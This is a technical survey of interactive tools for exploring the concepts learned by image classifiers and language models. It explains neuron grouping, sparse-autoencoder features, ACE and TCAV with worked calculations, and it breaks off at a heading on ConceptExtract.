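# Tools for exploring the concepts a deep network has learned

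## What a concept-space explorer does and which questions it can answer

A concept-space explorer is an interactive program for finding which patterns a trained neural network responds to. It runs the network on many inputs and sorts the internal responses, which are only numbers, into candidate concepts such as "dog face" or "snowy background". It then displays these concepts so that a person can search and compare them, usually with sample images or text snippets beside each one. Researchers first built such tools for image classifiers and later for language models.

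Concept-space explorers are needed because of the size of the networks. InceptionV1, the image classifier used as the test case in much of this work, has around 10,000 internal units, and a patient group of people could go through them one at a time. Language models are too large for that. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked with 65,000 learned patterns for each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, or about 1.7 million in total.

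### From a photograph to a concept

Suppose someone gives InceptionV1 a photograph of a Maltese, a small white dog, on a sofa. The network learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and it outputs a probability for each class. It gets from the photograph to these probabilities through a stack of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output.

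A neuron is one unit of a layer. In a convolutional network such as InceptionV1, it is a channel, in which a learned filter slides across the image and gives a number at every position. That number is the neuron's activation there, and the whole grid of numbers is its activation map. A neuron that responds to dog faces produces a map with high values where the Maltese's face is and low values over the sofa. Reducing the map to a single number is often useful. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019), an early explorer for image classes, uses the maximum, on the grounds that an average would understate a strong response.

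Neurons at different depths in a network respond to different features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes detectors for edges and curves in the early layers of InceptionV1 and detectors for floppy ears or wheels in the later layers. It also traces how the network combines eyes, snout, fur and tongue to detect a dog head.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item so that similar items lie close together. The activations of all the neurons in a layer form one such list for the Maltese photograph, and it should resemble the list for a Samoyed more than the list for a fire engine. Explorers also embed neurons, concepts and sentences. Because these lists can have hundreds or thousands of entries, most tools turn them into a flat map with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbours together when it places items on a plane.

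Here, a concept is a pattern in the data that a person can recognise and that a tool links to some part of the network. The concept space is the set of concepts a tool has extracted, together with a measure of how similar they are. A pattern can be a concept even if the network doesn't use it. For example, a neuron may respond to the sofa in every photograph of a Maltese dog even though the sofa has no effect on the answer "Maltese".

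### Why a single neuron is a poor unit

Neurons and concepts do not correspond one to one, so listing what activates each neuron is not enough to identify the concepts a network has learned.

Several neurons often respond to the same thing. In *NeuroCartography*, Park, Das and colleagues (2021) show that neurons 460 and 483 in mixed4c, a middle layer of InceptionV1, both respond to dog faces, and in much the same places of the image. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) found over a hundred dog-related neurons in ResNet50v2, another ImageNet classifier. Studying just one of them reveals little about how the network handles dogs. However, neurons with the same meaning are not necessarily interchangeable. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of a zebra and a striped boarfish look alike, but a network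 that has to tell the two animals apart may treat them very differently.

A single neuron can also respond to several unrelated patterns, and researchers then call it polysemantic. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues think it isn't detecting some subtle trait that cats and cars share, because images generated to excite the neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Such neurons make a network's wiring hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. Olah and colleagues suggest that the cause is superposition, in which the network spreads a concept across many neurons, presumably to fit in more concepts than it has neurons.

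Dreyer and colleagues measure polysemanticity by taking the images that excite a neuron most, using a second model to convert each image into an embedding, and splitting the embeddings into two clusters. They sum the embeddings in each cluster, and the score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two sums. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A neuron whose top images all show dog faces therefore scores near 0, and one whose top images mix cats with cars scores higher. In user studies with over 218 participants, this score and its companion measures correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. ResNet18, a narrow network, was more polysemantic, while the larger ResNet101 had more redundant neurons. This is roughly what we would expect from superposition, since a narrow network has fewer neurons to represent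 its concepts.

Researchers disagree about how much of a network is like this. *ESSI* (2026), a paper on searching for concepts in a vision model, treats polysemantic activations as the usual case. Olah and colleagues, who have spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, believe that the typical neuron is understandable, though they call their claims speculative and accept that a combination of neurons is sometimes better to study. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) compared 192 neurons from each of the 24 layers of TabPFN, a network for tabular data, with diagnostic codes from emergency-department records. Fewer than 1% of the neurons had a statistically significant and selective association with particular codes. This may understate how many neurons are understandable, because a neuron could respond cleanly to something for which the list has no code.

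Explorers handle redundant and polysemantic neurons in different ways. NeuroCartography groups neurons that respond alike, which deals with redundancy but does not split a polysemantic neuron into its parts. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) instead groups pieces of images by how a whole layer responds to each piece. Most tools for language models rely on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, together with its activation on each input, is a feature. A feature is meant to stand for one concept where the neurons mixed several, but Yan and colleagues caution that many features are still polysemantic.

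### The steps from activations to a map

The activation atlas, a 2019 map of InceptionV1, shows the procedure in a simple form. According to Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, its makers fed a million images through the network and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They used UMAP to place these records on a plane, divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and generated a picture to represent each average. In the 2019 article of the same title, the atlas has regions for food, buildings, animal ears and watery backgrounds, and each cell is labelled with the class it most supports.

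Later tools follow much the same course:

1. Collect activations. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, ran the small language model SmolLM2 on 1.7 million sentences and kept the 16 passages that excited each feature most.
2. Choose a unit: a neuron, a piece of an image, or a feature.
3. Group the units that belong together, by some measure of similarity.
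4. Name the groups or their members. Park and colleagues wrote their labels by hand. Marcílio-Jr and Eler had a language model, GPT-5-mini, describe every feature.
5. Lay out the result as a map or a graph.
6. Browse it, from a region down to the images or sentences behind a point. In a worked example for NeuroCartography, a user notices that one "dog face" neuron sits apart from the others, looks at its surroundings and finds "furry body" and "furry head".
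7. Check. A name that fits the top examples is still a guess, so the user can try it on new inputs, or change the activation and watch the output. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, built both tests into their explorer for language models.

Tools differ in which steps they take and in what order. SAEfarer, presented in Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini's *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), lists features in a table instead of drawing a map. It ranks them, for instance by how often the classifier errs on the texts that activate them. Both ConceptViz and Marcílio-Jr and Eler's Concept Explorer change the order, starting from a written description of each feature and grouping the features by those descriptions, so a bad description puts a feature in the wrong group.

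### How much data, and how fine a concept

Two settings determine what a person can ask of an explorer, and both go by the name of granularity.

Data granularity is the amount of data an explanation covers. For the whole model, a typical question is what the network has learned and what it lacks. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, found no neuron in ResNet50v2 for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford. For one class, a user might ask which concepts count towards the class "Maltese". Hohman and colleagues found that InceptionV1's prediction of "tench", a fish, depends on a pattern of hands holding fish, presumably because anglers pose with their catch. For a single input, the question is usually about a mistake, such as why the network classified a Samoyed as a wolf. Huang and colleagues give "snowy background" as an example of an answer a tool might return.

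The same levels apply to text. Kerrigan and colleagues gave SAEfarer's testers a news article classifier and suggested that they look for features associated with the label "Sports" or with errors.

An explorer can also show how the concepts in two models differ. Dreyer and colleagues found that one version of ResNet50 used a single mop-like concept for both mops and the Komondor, a dog whose white coat looks like a mop. ResNet50v2, which was trained for longer, had a separate concept for the breed.

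Concept granularity is how specific the concepts are, from "animal" to "dog face" to "furry dog face". ConceptViz divides its features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters as the user zooms in, and ConceptExplainer lets the user set the number of clusters. Knauer and colleagues took their levels of granularity from medical codes, where R covers signs and symptoms, R57 covers shock, and R570 covers cardiogenic shock. They define a neuron's selectivity for a concept as that concept's share of the neuron's total association with all the concepts on the list. Each share tends to be larger with 24 broad codes than with 354 fine ones, regardless of how the neuron behaves, so selectivity scores from coarse and fine lists can't be compared.

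A tool can offer either kind of granularity without the other. Concept Explorer lets its user move from broad families of features to rare individual ones, but has no view for a class or for one chosen input. SAEfarer relates features to the whole dataset, to a class and, one feature at a time, to any text the user types in, but it offers features at only one level of detail. Its testers noticed this gap, and several wanted to analyse related features together.

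### What "similar" means in each tool

Readers will naturally take neighbouring points on a map for related concepts. How the concepts are related depends on the tool, even when the network is the same.

NeuroCartography groups neurons when the strongly activated parts of their activation maps overlap, and separately places neurons near one another on a map when they often respond to the same images. "Dog face" and "dog tail" can therefore be neighbours on the map and still belong to different groups. In Summit, which studies the same network, each point on the map is a class, and two classes lie close together when they excite the same neurons. ConceptExplainer shows only whether two concepts share a cluster, not how similar they are.

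SemanticLens compares neurons by using a second model to represent the images that activate each one. Neurons that respond to zebra stripes and boarfish stripes would therefore be close together, regardless of how the network uses them.

ConceptViz and Yan and colleagues' SAE Semantic Explorer are both used to study Gemma-2-2b. ConceptViz compares the wording of feature descriptions, whereas SAE Semantic Explorer compares the directions of the features. Two features with nearly the same description but directions at right angles would be close together in ConceptViz and far apart in SAE Semantic Explorer. Both pictures would be valid, but a reader who interpreted distance the same way in both would draw false conclusions. ConceptTracer and SAEfarer score how closely a neuron or feature is associated with a label, and do not measure similarity between concepts.

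| System | Year | Model studied | What it groups or ranks | What "similar" means | Data levels | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, Hohman and colleagues | 2019 | InceptionV1 | Classes, by their most active neurons | Two classes excite the same neurons | Model, class | Anyone with a web browser |
| NeuroCartography, Park and colleagues | 2021 | InceptionV1 | Neurons within a layer | Overlapping activation maps (groups); response to the same images (map) | Model, class | Practitioners and researchers |
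| ConceptExplainer, Huang and colleagues | 2022 | GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) | Pieces of images, then the resulting concepts | Same cluster or not | Model, class, instance | Non-experts |
| SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues | 2025 | ResNet50v2 and other image models | Neurons | A second model gives their top images similar embeddings | Model, class, instance | People who debug or audit models |
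| ConceptViz, Li and colleagues | 2025 | Gemma-2-2b | Features | Similar written descriptions | Model, instance | Language-model experts |
| SAE Semantic Explorer, Yan and colleagues | 2025 | Gemma-2-2b | Features that match a list of concepts | Similar directions | Model, layer by layer | Researchers |
| Concept Explorer, Marcílio-Jr and Eler | 2026 | SmolLM2 | Features | Similar written descriptions | Model | Analysts of features |
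| ConceptTracer, Knauer and colleagues | 2026 | TabPFN | Pairs of neuron and concept | No similarity; strength of association with a label | Model, layer by layer | Researchers and practitioners |
| SAEfarer, Kerrigan and colleagues | 2026 | A BERT classifier of news topics | Features, ranked | No similarity; link to predictions and errors | Model, class, instance (one feature at a time) | Machine-learning practitioners |

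## Grouping neurons that respond to the same images

Grouping neurons by the images they respond to requires only a record of how strongly each neuron responded to each image, without labels or a second model. NeuroCartography groups InceptionV1's neurons in two rounds, first comparing which images two neurons respond to, and then where in those images they respond. Two earlier programs, CNNVis and Summit, had simpler versions of some of these steps.

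### CNNVis and Summit

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, built CNNVis for engineers who wanted to know why a network was performing badly. They assume that neurons with similar activations have similar roles. They average each neuron's activation over all training images of a class, which gives one number per class, and then use a standard clustering algorithm to group neurons with similar lists of numbers. Their test network sorted small photographs into ten classes, so each neuron had ten numbers. This summary is coarse enough that a wheel detector and a windscreen detector could have nearly the same numbers, because both respond to cars and trucks.

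Liu and colleagues expected mistakes in the clustering, so they let users drag a neuron from one cluster to another. One expert found a neuron for colour patches in a cluster of stripe detectors and moved it. The expert also used the clusters to compare networks of different widths. In a network four times as wide as the original, several neurons in the early layers had learned almost the same pattern, and the network was overfitting, with a loss of 0.04 on the training images and 0.51 on the test images. In a network a quarter as wide as the original, some clusters in the last convolutional layer still mixed trucks with cars, and the error rate rose from 11.33% to 17.39%.

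Summit counts how often each neuron is among the most active for a class, rather than grouping neurons. For every image, Hohman and colleagues rank a layer's neurons by their maximum activation and mark neurons from the top until the marked ones account for 3% of the sum of these maximums. A neuron's score for the class "tench" is the number of tench images in which it is marked.

Hohman and colleagues count connections in a similar way. To measure how much one neuron influences a later one, the program runs the earlier neuron's activation map through the filter that links the two and takes the highest value of the result. For each image, it records the five earlier neurons that most influence each later neuron. A neuron that mainly suppresses the later one will therefore rarely appear among the five. Personalized PageRank, an algorithm that scores a graph's nodes by their links and starting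 weights, then picks out the neurons and connections that matter most for the class. They call the result an attribution graph.

The graph for tench has many detectors for fingers, hands and people in the early layers, but detectors for fish and scales don't appear until mixed4d, a middle layer. Hohman and colleagues then looked at the lionfish, which has venomous spines and which people do not usually hold. Its graph has no detectors for people. The comparison is a sensible check on the explanation that the network learned about hands from anglers' photographs.

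Counting also makes neurons that respond to everything look important. Hohman and colleagues found five that reacted to irrelevant features whatever the image showed, including one that responded to the frame of the picture. Because these neurons had ranked as important for many classes, the researchers removed them and recomputed all the graphs. Summit also draws every neuron separately, so several neurons that respond to dog faces appear as separate nodes. NeuroCartography, which shares three authors with Summit, merges them.

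### Comparing lists of images

For each neuron, Park and colleagues rank the 1.2 million ImageNet images by the highest value in the neuron's activation map and keep the top 200. They measure the similarity of two neurons by the Jaccard similarity of their lists, which is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Identical lists score 1, and two lists that share 100 of their 200 images score 100/300, or about 0.33.

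The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons, so NeuroCartography uses two hashing techniques to avoid comparing every pair. The first, min-hashing, shuffles all the images into a random order and records which image on each neuron's list comes first. The probability that two neurons have the same first image equals the Jaccard similarity of their lists. This is because, as Leskovec (2025) explains in *Mining Massive Datasets*, every image on either list is equally likely to come first, and the two neurons' first images match only if that image is on both lists.

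A single shuffle says little about a pair, so the second technique, locality-sensitive hashing, combines many of them. It divides each neuron's answers into b bands of r answers each. Two neurons share a bucket if all r answers agree in at least one band. With a Jaccard similarity of s, the answers in one band all agree with probability sʳ, and no band agrees completely with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. The chance that the pair shares a bucket is therefore:

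P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

Raising r makes a match less likely, and raising b gives a pair more chances to match. In Leskovec's example, with r = 5 and b = 20, a pair with similarity 0.8 has a 0.9996 probability of sharing a bucket, and a pair with similarity 0.3 has a probability of 0.047.

Park and colleagues chose r = 3 and b = 2,000, which is far more lenient. They do not report the resulting probabilities, but these can be calculated from the settings. If two neurons share about 36 of their 200 images, their similarity is about 0.1. Each band then matches with probability 0.001, and the probability that at least one band matches is P = 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.86. With 26 shared images the chances are about even, and with 67 a match is practically certain.

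This threshold is low, but two lists of 200 images drawn at random from 1.2 million would share only 0.03 images on average, so 36 is about a thousand times the overlap expected by chance. A stricter threshold would also miss real matches. ImageNet has dozens of dog breeds with roughly 1,200 images each, so two neurons can both detect dog faces even though their top 200 images are mostly different.

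The grouping step is more questionable. In Leskovec's account, a shared bucket only makes two items a candidate pair, and the program should then check how similar they are. Park and colleagues skip that check and put the two neurons in the same group. Their rule also groups neurons A, B and C together if A shares a bucket with B and B shares one with C, even if A and C have no images in common.

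The hashing probably saves little time for a network of this size. A layer of 1,000 neurons, about the largest in InceptionV1, has 499,500 pairs. Comparing the image lists of every pair exactly would take half a second at a million comparisons a second, the rate Leskovec assumes for documents. Park and colleagues report that the slow part was computing the activation maps for all the images, which they did twice at about five hours each. Hashing would save more time for a layer with hundreds of thousands of units.

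### Comparing where neurons respond

Neurons for cars and neurons for roads respond to many of the same photographs, because cars are usually on roads. To separate them, NeuroCartography compares activation maps within each group it has formed. It draws up to 100 images at random from the members' combined top-200 lists. For each image, it marks the cells in each neuron's map where the activation is above zero. The overlap of two maps is again their Jaccard similarity, the number of cells marked in both divided by the number marked in at least one.

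The program hashes these grids with r = 15 and b = 20, and puts two neurons in the same final group if they share a bucket for at least one image. If their overlap on an image is 0.7, any given band matches with probability 0.0047, and the probability P that they share a bucket for that image is about 0.09. But they need to match on only one of up to 100 images, so they have up to 100 chances to be grouped. The table below is calculated from the published settings, assuming that the overlap is the same in every image and that matches on different images are independent.

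| Overlap of the two maps | Chance of a merger with 1 image | With 10 images | With 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0006 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.61 | over 0.999 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

Two neurons are almost sure to be merged if their maps overlap by 0.7 in every image. They are also almost sure to be merged if their maps overlap by 0.9 in one image and hardly at all in the other 99, which is harder to justify. Coarse maps make such chance overlaps more likely. In the last layers of InceptionV1, a map has only 7 by 7 cells, and two neurons that each respond in just one cell have an overlap of 1 if they happen to share that cell.

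Park and colleagues call everything above zero "high activation". InceptionV1 replaces all negative values with zero, so any response counts, and the yes-and-no grid doesn't distinguish weak responses from strong ones. The difference can matter, as *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) shows for neuron 379 in the layer mixed3b, which detects curves. The neuron fires in 11% of cases, mostly weakly. When it fires strongly, the image reliably contains a curve at the right angle, whereas weak responses often come from curves that are too flat or slightly turned.

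The groups also depend heavily on r. Park and colleagues tried values from 2 to 5 for the image lists and from 2 to 30 for the maps, and chose 3 and 15 because the image patches in the resulting groups looked coherent. By the same formula, and with the number of bands unchanged, two neurons with a list similarity of 0.1 would almost certainly match at r = 2, but the probability falls to 0.02 at r = 5. Two neurons whose maps overlap by 0.7 in all 100 images are nearly certain to merge at r = 15, but the probability is 0.04 at r = 30. The number of groups InceptionV1 appears to have therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of r. Because they chose r by looking at patches, their later crowd study, in which people judged whether the patches in a group belonged together, is not a fully independent test.

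### When location is a poor guide to meaning

The method counts neurons as detecting the same thing if they respond in the same place. This criterion is too narrow, most clearly for curve detectors. Mixed3b has about ten, each for curves of one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Park and colleagues noticed that NeuroCartography groups these neurons when it compares image lists but separates them when it compares maps.

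The findings of Cammarata and colleagues help explain this. Many of the images that excite neuron 379 most are of clocks. A circle contains curves of every orientation, so a clock face can excite several curve detectors at once. The same photograph then appears on several lists, even though each detector responds to a different part of the rim.

Whether curve detectors should be split by orientation depends on what the groups are for. Assembling a circle requires distinguishing curves that open left from curves that open right. But Olah and colleagues have good reason to treat the detectors as one family. When they rotated an image that excited one detector, that detector gradually stopped firing and the one for the next orientation started. Measuring how much the locations of the detectors' responses overlap cannot capture this relationship.

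Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, built symmetry into a variant of the sparse autoencoder called a group crosscoder. Gorton ran 32 versions of each image through InceptionV1, at 16 rotations with and without a mirror flip, and recorded the activations at the corresponding point in every version. The crosscoder takes only the activations for the original image as input and learns to predict those for all 32 versions. Each feature it learns therefore has 32 blocks of numbers, one per version, and rotating the feature amounts to moving the blocks round in a circle.

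To compare two features, Gorton tries all 32 rearrangements and keeps the highest cosine similarity, so two curve detectors that differ only in orientation count as nearly identical. On mixed3b, the clusters largely correspond to the families that researchers had earlier described by hand. The blocks also show a feature's symmetry. A line detector matches itself after half a turn, while a curve detector does so only after a full turn. But the researcher has to choose the transformations in advance. Rotations and flips suit curves, but it is less obvious which transformations would group neurons for different views of a dog, for example.

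Grouping neurons by where they respond in an image can also put together neurons that detect different things. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes a neuron in mixed3b that responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. At the edge of a furry animal, its map would overlap with that of any neuron that detects boundaries at the same angle, with or without fur. If the two neurons also share enough top images, one such photograph may be enough to group them.

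Polysemantic neurons, which the method cannot divide, are a more serious problem. The grouping rules suggest that such a neuron can not only end up in the wrong group but also merge groups for unrelated concepts. Suppose the neuron that responds to both cats and cars shares 50 of its top 200 images with a neuron for cats and another 50 with a neuron for cars. Each pair then has a similarity of 0.14 and shares a bucket with a probability above 0.99. When the program compares maps, the neuron can match the cat neuron on a picture of a cat and the car neuron on a picture of a car. If each neuron can belong to only one group, all three neurons end up in the same group. Park and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

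Dividing such neurons requires a unit of analysis other than the neuron. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1 and examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three features: a detector for each orientation and a leftover detector for both. The leftover detector was weaker in autoencoders with a higher penalty on activity, which suggests that it was an error of the method. Gorton also found features for curve orientations that no single neuron covers, so grouping neurons could not have revealed them. The paper is an early report based on selected examples and does not establish what share of polysemantic neurons an autoencoder can divide.

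Gorton also samples images from ten levels of activation, from barely active to the maximum, because looking only at the images that activate a feature most can give a false impression of what it does. NeuroCartography's lists contain only the most strongly activating images, one in every 6,000.

### Placing neurons by what occurs together

NeuroCartography maps neurons with a separate calculation. The program learns an embedding for each neuron from pairs of neurons that respond to the same photographs, regardless of where in the image they respond.

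To find these pairs, Park and colleagues reuse the top-200 lists. For each image, they collect the neurons that have it on their list, shuffle them, and pair each neuron with the next one in the shuffled order. An image with 50 such neurons gives 49 of the 1,225 possible pairs. They argue that the missing pairs follow indirectly, because if A is related to B and B to C, then A is related to C. This often holds, but it can fail. For example, "dog face" may be related to "grass" and "grass" to "football", even though dogs have little to do with football.

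Learning then consists of making the following quantity small, summed over all the sampled pairs of neurons i and j:

−log σ(vᵢ·vⱼ) − Σₘ [log(1 − σ(vᵢ·vₘ)) + log(1 − σ(vⱼ·vₘ))]

Here v is a neuron's embedding, and the dot product vᵢ·vⱼ is large when two embeddings are long and point the same way. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a related pair, a dot product of 0 gives σ = 0.5 and a first term of 0.69, while a dot product of 3 gives σ = 0.95 and a first term of 0.05. Each training step therefore moves the two embeddings closer together, by less as they align.

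The sum over m is known as negative sampling. For every related pair, the program draws ten other neurons at random from the same layer and pushes their embeddings away. Park and colleagues introduce this to speed up training, but the method would not work without it. With only the first term, the program could make the total arbitrarily small by giving every neuron the same long embedding, and the map would be a single point. The random draw sometimes picks a neuron that is related, and the program then pushes apart two embeddings that should be close.

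After training, the program uses UMAP to reduce the embeddings to two dimensions. On the resulting map, neurons that respond to watermarks, which can appear on a picture of anything, are far from all the others. As with the grouping, Park and colleagues chose training settings that gave good visual results, and they note that more rounds of training usually make the clusters more distinct. Clear gaps between clusters are therefore weak evidence that the network itself separates those neurons sharply.

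*Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (2022) applies the same idea to a network that is still learning. It samples pairs of co-activated neurons from one base model at one point in training and uses them to set up a shared space for comparing neurons across models and training stages. Its stated aim is to account for neurons that respond to several concepts, as well as concepts represented by several neurons. But each neuron still has only one position at a given stage, so a neuron that responds to both cats and cars has to lie near one of those concepts or somewhere between them.

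### Scores for a class and the concept cascade

When a user selects a class, NeuroCartography shows the groups of neurons that matter for that class. For each image of the class, the program finds the five neurons in each layer with the highest maximum activation. A neuron's importance is the number of images in which it is among these five. A group's importance is the average importance of its ten most important neurons, or of all its neurons if it has fewer than ten. The lines between groups show the average influence of one group's neurons on another's, which the program computes much as Summit does.

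Taking a fixed number of neurons is a step back from Summit's 3% rule. Hohman and colleagues had considered a fixed number for activations but preferred the 3% rule, because a fixed number handles two cases badly. If the number is five and only one neuron responds strongly, four weak ones still count as important. If twenty respond about equally, fifteen are left out. Both rules measure how active a neuron is, not whether the network's answer would change without it.

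The concept cascade is closer to an experiment on the network. The user picks a group, and the program sets every value in its members' activation maps to 1. It then runs the later layers on these values, without an input image, and highlights the groups that become active. Park and colleagues started from a group for dog faces in mixed4c and reached more specific groups in later layers, such as one for furry dog faces. They also started from a neuron in mixed3b that detects curves of one orientation and found more curve detectors in the next layer. Earlier researchers had identified such neurons by hand.

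Because the cascade runs through the network's real weights, it can show that one concept is able to excite another, which co-occurrence in photographs cannot. But it starts from activations that no photograph produces. For a curve detector, a starting map filled with ones amounts to the same curve at every position. According to Cammarata and colleagues, curve detectors fire at only about 10% of positions. A value of 1 is also unnaturally faint. Neuron 379 averages about −200 before the network cuts off negative numbers, and Cammarata and colleagues sorted its activations in steps of 100. The signal's size matters because InceptionV1 adds a constant to each neuron's input and cuts off negative results, so a faint signal and a strong one can excite different later neurons. In a purely linear network, the size would not affect which later neurons respond most.

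## Extracting concepts from image segments and scoring their influence

A program can divide photographs into segments and group those instead of grouping neurons. A patch of a cat's face and a patch of a car bonnet may activate the same polysemantic neuron, but they should activate the rest of the layer differently, so a program that compares whole-layer responses can put them in separate groups.

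*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which finds groups of similar image patches for one class at a time, then uses an older method, TCAV, to score each group's influence on that class.

### ACE: from a class's images to groups of patches

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes and the classifier Inception-V3, a successor to InceptionV1. For each class, the program works as follows:

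1. Take 50 training images of the class. SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, cuts each image into 15 segments, then separately into 50 and into 80. The three sizes are meant to capture whole objects, parts of objects, and textures.
2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size, fill the empty area with grey, and record the activations it produces in a late layer called mixed_8.
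3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and keeps adjusting the centres. Keep only the 40 segments closest to each centre.
4. Drop clusters that are not typical of the class. A cluster stays if its segments come from more than half of the images. It also stays if they come from more than a quarter of the images and number over 50, or if they number over 100. These sizes must refer to clusters before the trimming in step 3, since 40 segments can never exceed 50.
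5. Score the remaining clusters with TCAV.

Step 4 removes, for example, a cluster of grass patches that all come from one photograph of a police van.

The 50 images yield 7,250 segments, and 25 clusters of 40 can hold at most 1,000 of them. ACE therefore discards at least 86% of the segments, which helps explain why the remaining groups look so consistent. When 30 people had to pick the odd one out of six images, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants agreed less on what the concepts were. On average, 56% described a concept with the most common word or a synonym of it.

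Ghorbani and colleagues also checked whether the top-scoring concepts matter to the network. On 1,000 new images, the five most important concepts alone gave about 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify over 80% of the images it had got right. They also scattered patches of a class's four most important concepts over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class, whereas random guessing would be right once in a thousand tries. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 basketball training images they checked.

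Later methods do better on such tests. *FACE* (2025) compares ACE with three methods that break a layer's activations down into a few recurring patterns. On ResNet-34 and 10,000 ImageNet images, ACE scored substantially lower when concepts were added or removed. The paper introduces one of those three methods, but it plausibly attributes ACE's lower scores to segmentation, which creates artificial edges and splits objects into fragments.

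### TCAV: the direction of a concept and its effect on a class

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) designed TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) for concepts that a user defines with examples, such as 30 pictures of striped things from a search engine. ACE uses its clusters of segments as the examples instead.

The program first finds the concept's direction in a layer. It records the layer's activations for the concept examples and for a set of random images, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations, and the concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to it, pointing to the side with the concept examples.

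The program then calculates whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the output for the class. For an image x and a class k, the sensitivity is:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [hₖ(f(x) + εv) − hₖ(f(x))] / ε = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations, v is the CAV scaled to length 1, and hₖ is the rest of the network, from that layer up to the raw output for class k. The gradient ∇hₖ lists how fast the output changes with each activation. For example, in a layer of two neurons with a gradient of (2, −1) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more of the concept would raise the output for this image.

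The TCAV score is the share of the class's images, Xₖ, with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = |{x ∈ Xₖ : S(x) > 0}| / |Xₖ|

If strengthening the concept "striped" would raise the zebra output for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9. The score depends only on the sign of each photograph's sensitivity to the concept, so a concept that raises the output only slightly in every photograph still scores 1. Kim and colleagues point out that one could use the size of the sensitivities instead. A single score per class can also hide differences between the images in that class.

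Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if neither has a theme. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, with new random images each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Scores for meaningless directions should average 0.5, because reversing a direction flips the sign of every sensitivity and turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2.

A concept can pass this test even if its influence is small. Suppose its scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 500 runs, the average is 4.5 standard errors from 0.5, which is clearly significant. With 20 runs, it is only 0.9 standard errors away, and the concept fails the test. The number of runs therefore affects which concepts count as influential.

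### ConceptExplainer: joining the two on GoogLeNet

ConceptExplainer, by Huang and colleagues, runs ACE and then TCAV. By default, it takes 50 images per class and cuts them into segments at the same three sizes as ACE. It embeds the segments in GoogLeNet's mixed4c layer and sorts them into 10 clusters. For each cluster, it trains 20 CAVs against different random examples, averages their TCAV scores, and drops the concept if the scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. The paper gives the significance threshold as p > 0.01, apparently a typo for p < 0.01.

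This process produced 1,211 concepts from 143 randomly chosen classes. Huang and colleagues do not report how many candidates they dropped, but 10 clusters per class would make 1,430, so the filter would have removed 219, or about 15%.

The filter checks whether a concept has a consistent influence, so a jumble of patches can pass it. Ghorbani and colleagues also found some incoherent concepts, but never among the five most important for a class. ConceptExplainer shows users the lower-ranked concepts too, and some participants in its user study got stuck on patches with no common pattern. ConceptExplainer's use of 10 clusters instead of 25 may contribute, because the average cluster starts with 725 segments rather than 290 and is more likely to mix different things.

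Because the program extracts concepts class by class, it may find "snowy background" once for huskies and again for wolves. A second round of clustering groups such concepts across classes. The user can choose k-means or agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups. By default, the program uses the number of clusters with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

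Under this measure, two concepts are similar only if they share a cluster, so concepts on either side of a cluster boundary count as no more alike than zebra stripes and car windows. Using fewer clusters can make them fully similar, even though the network has not changed.

### ConceptExtract: letting a person define the concept

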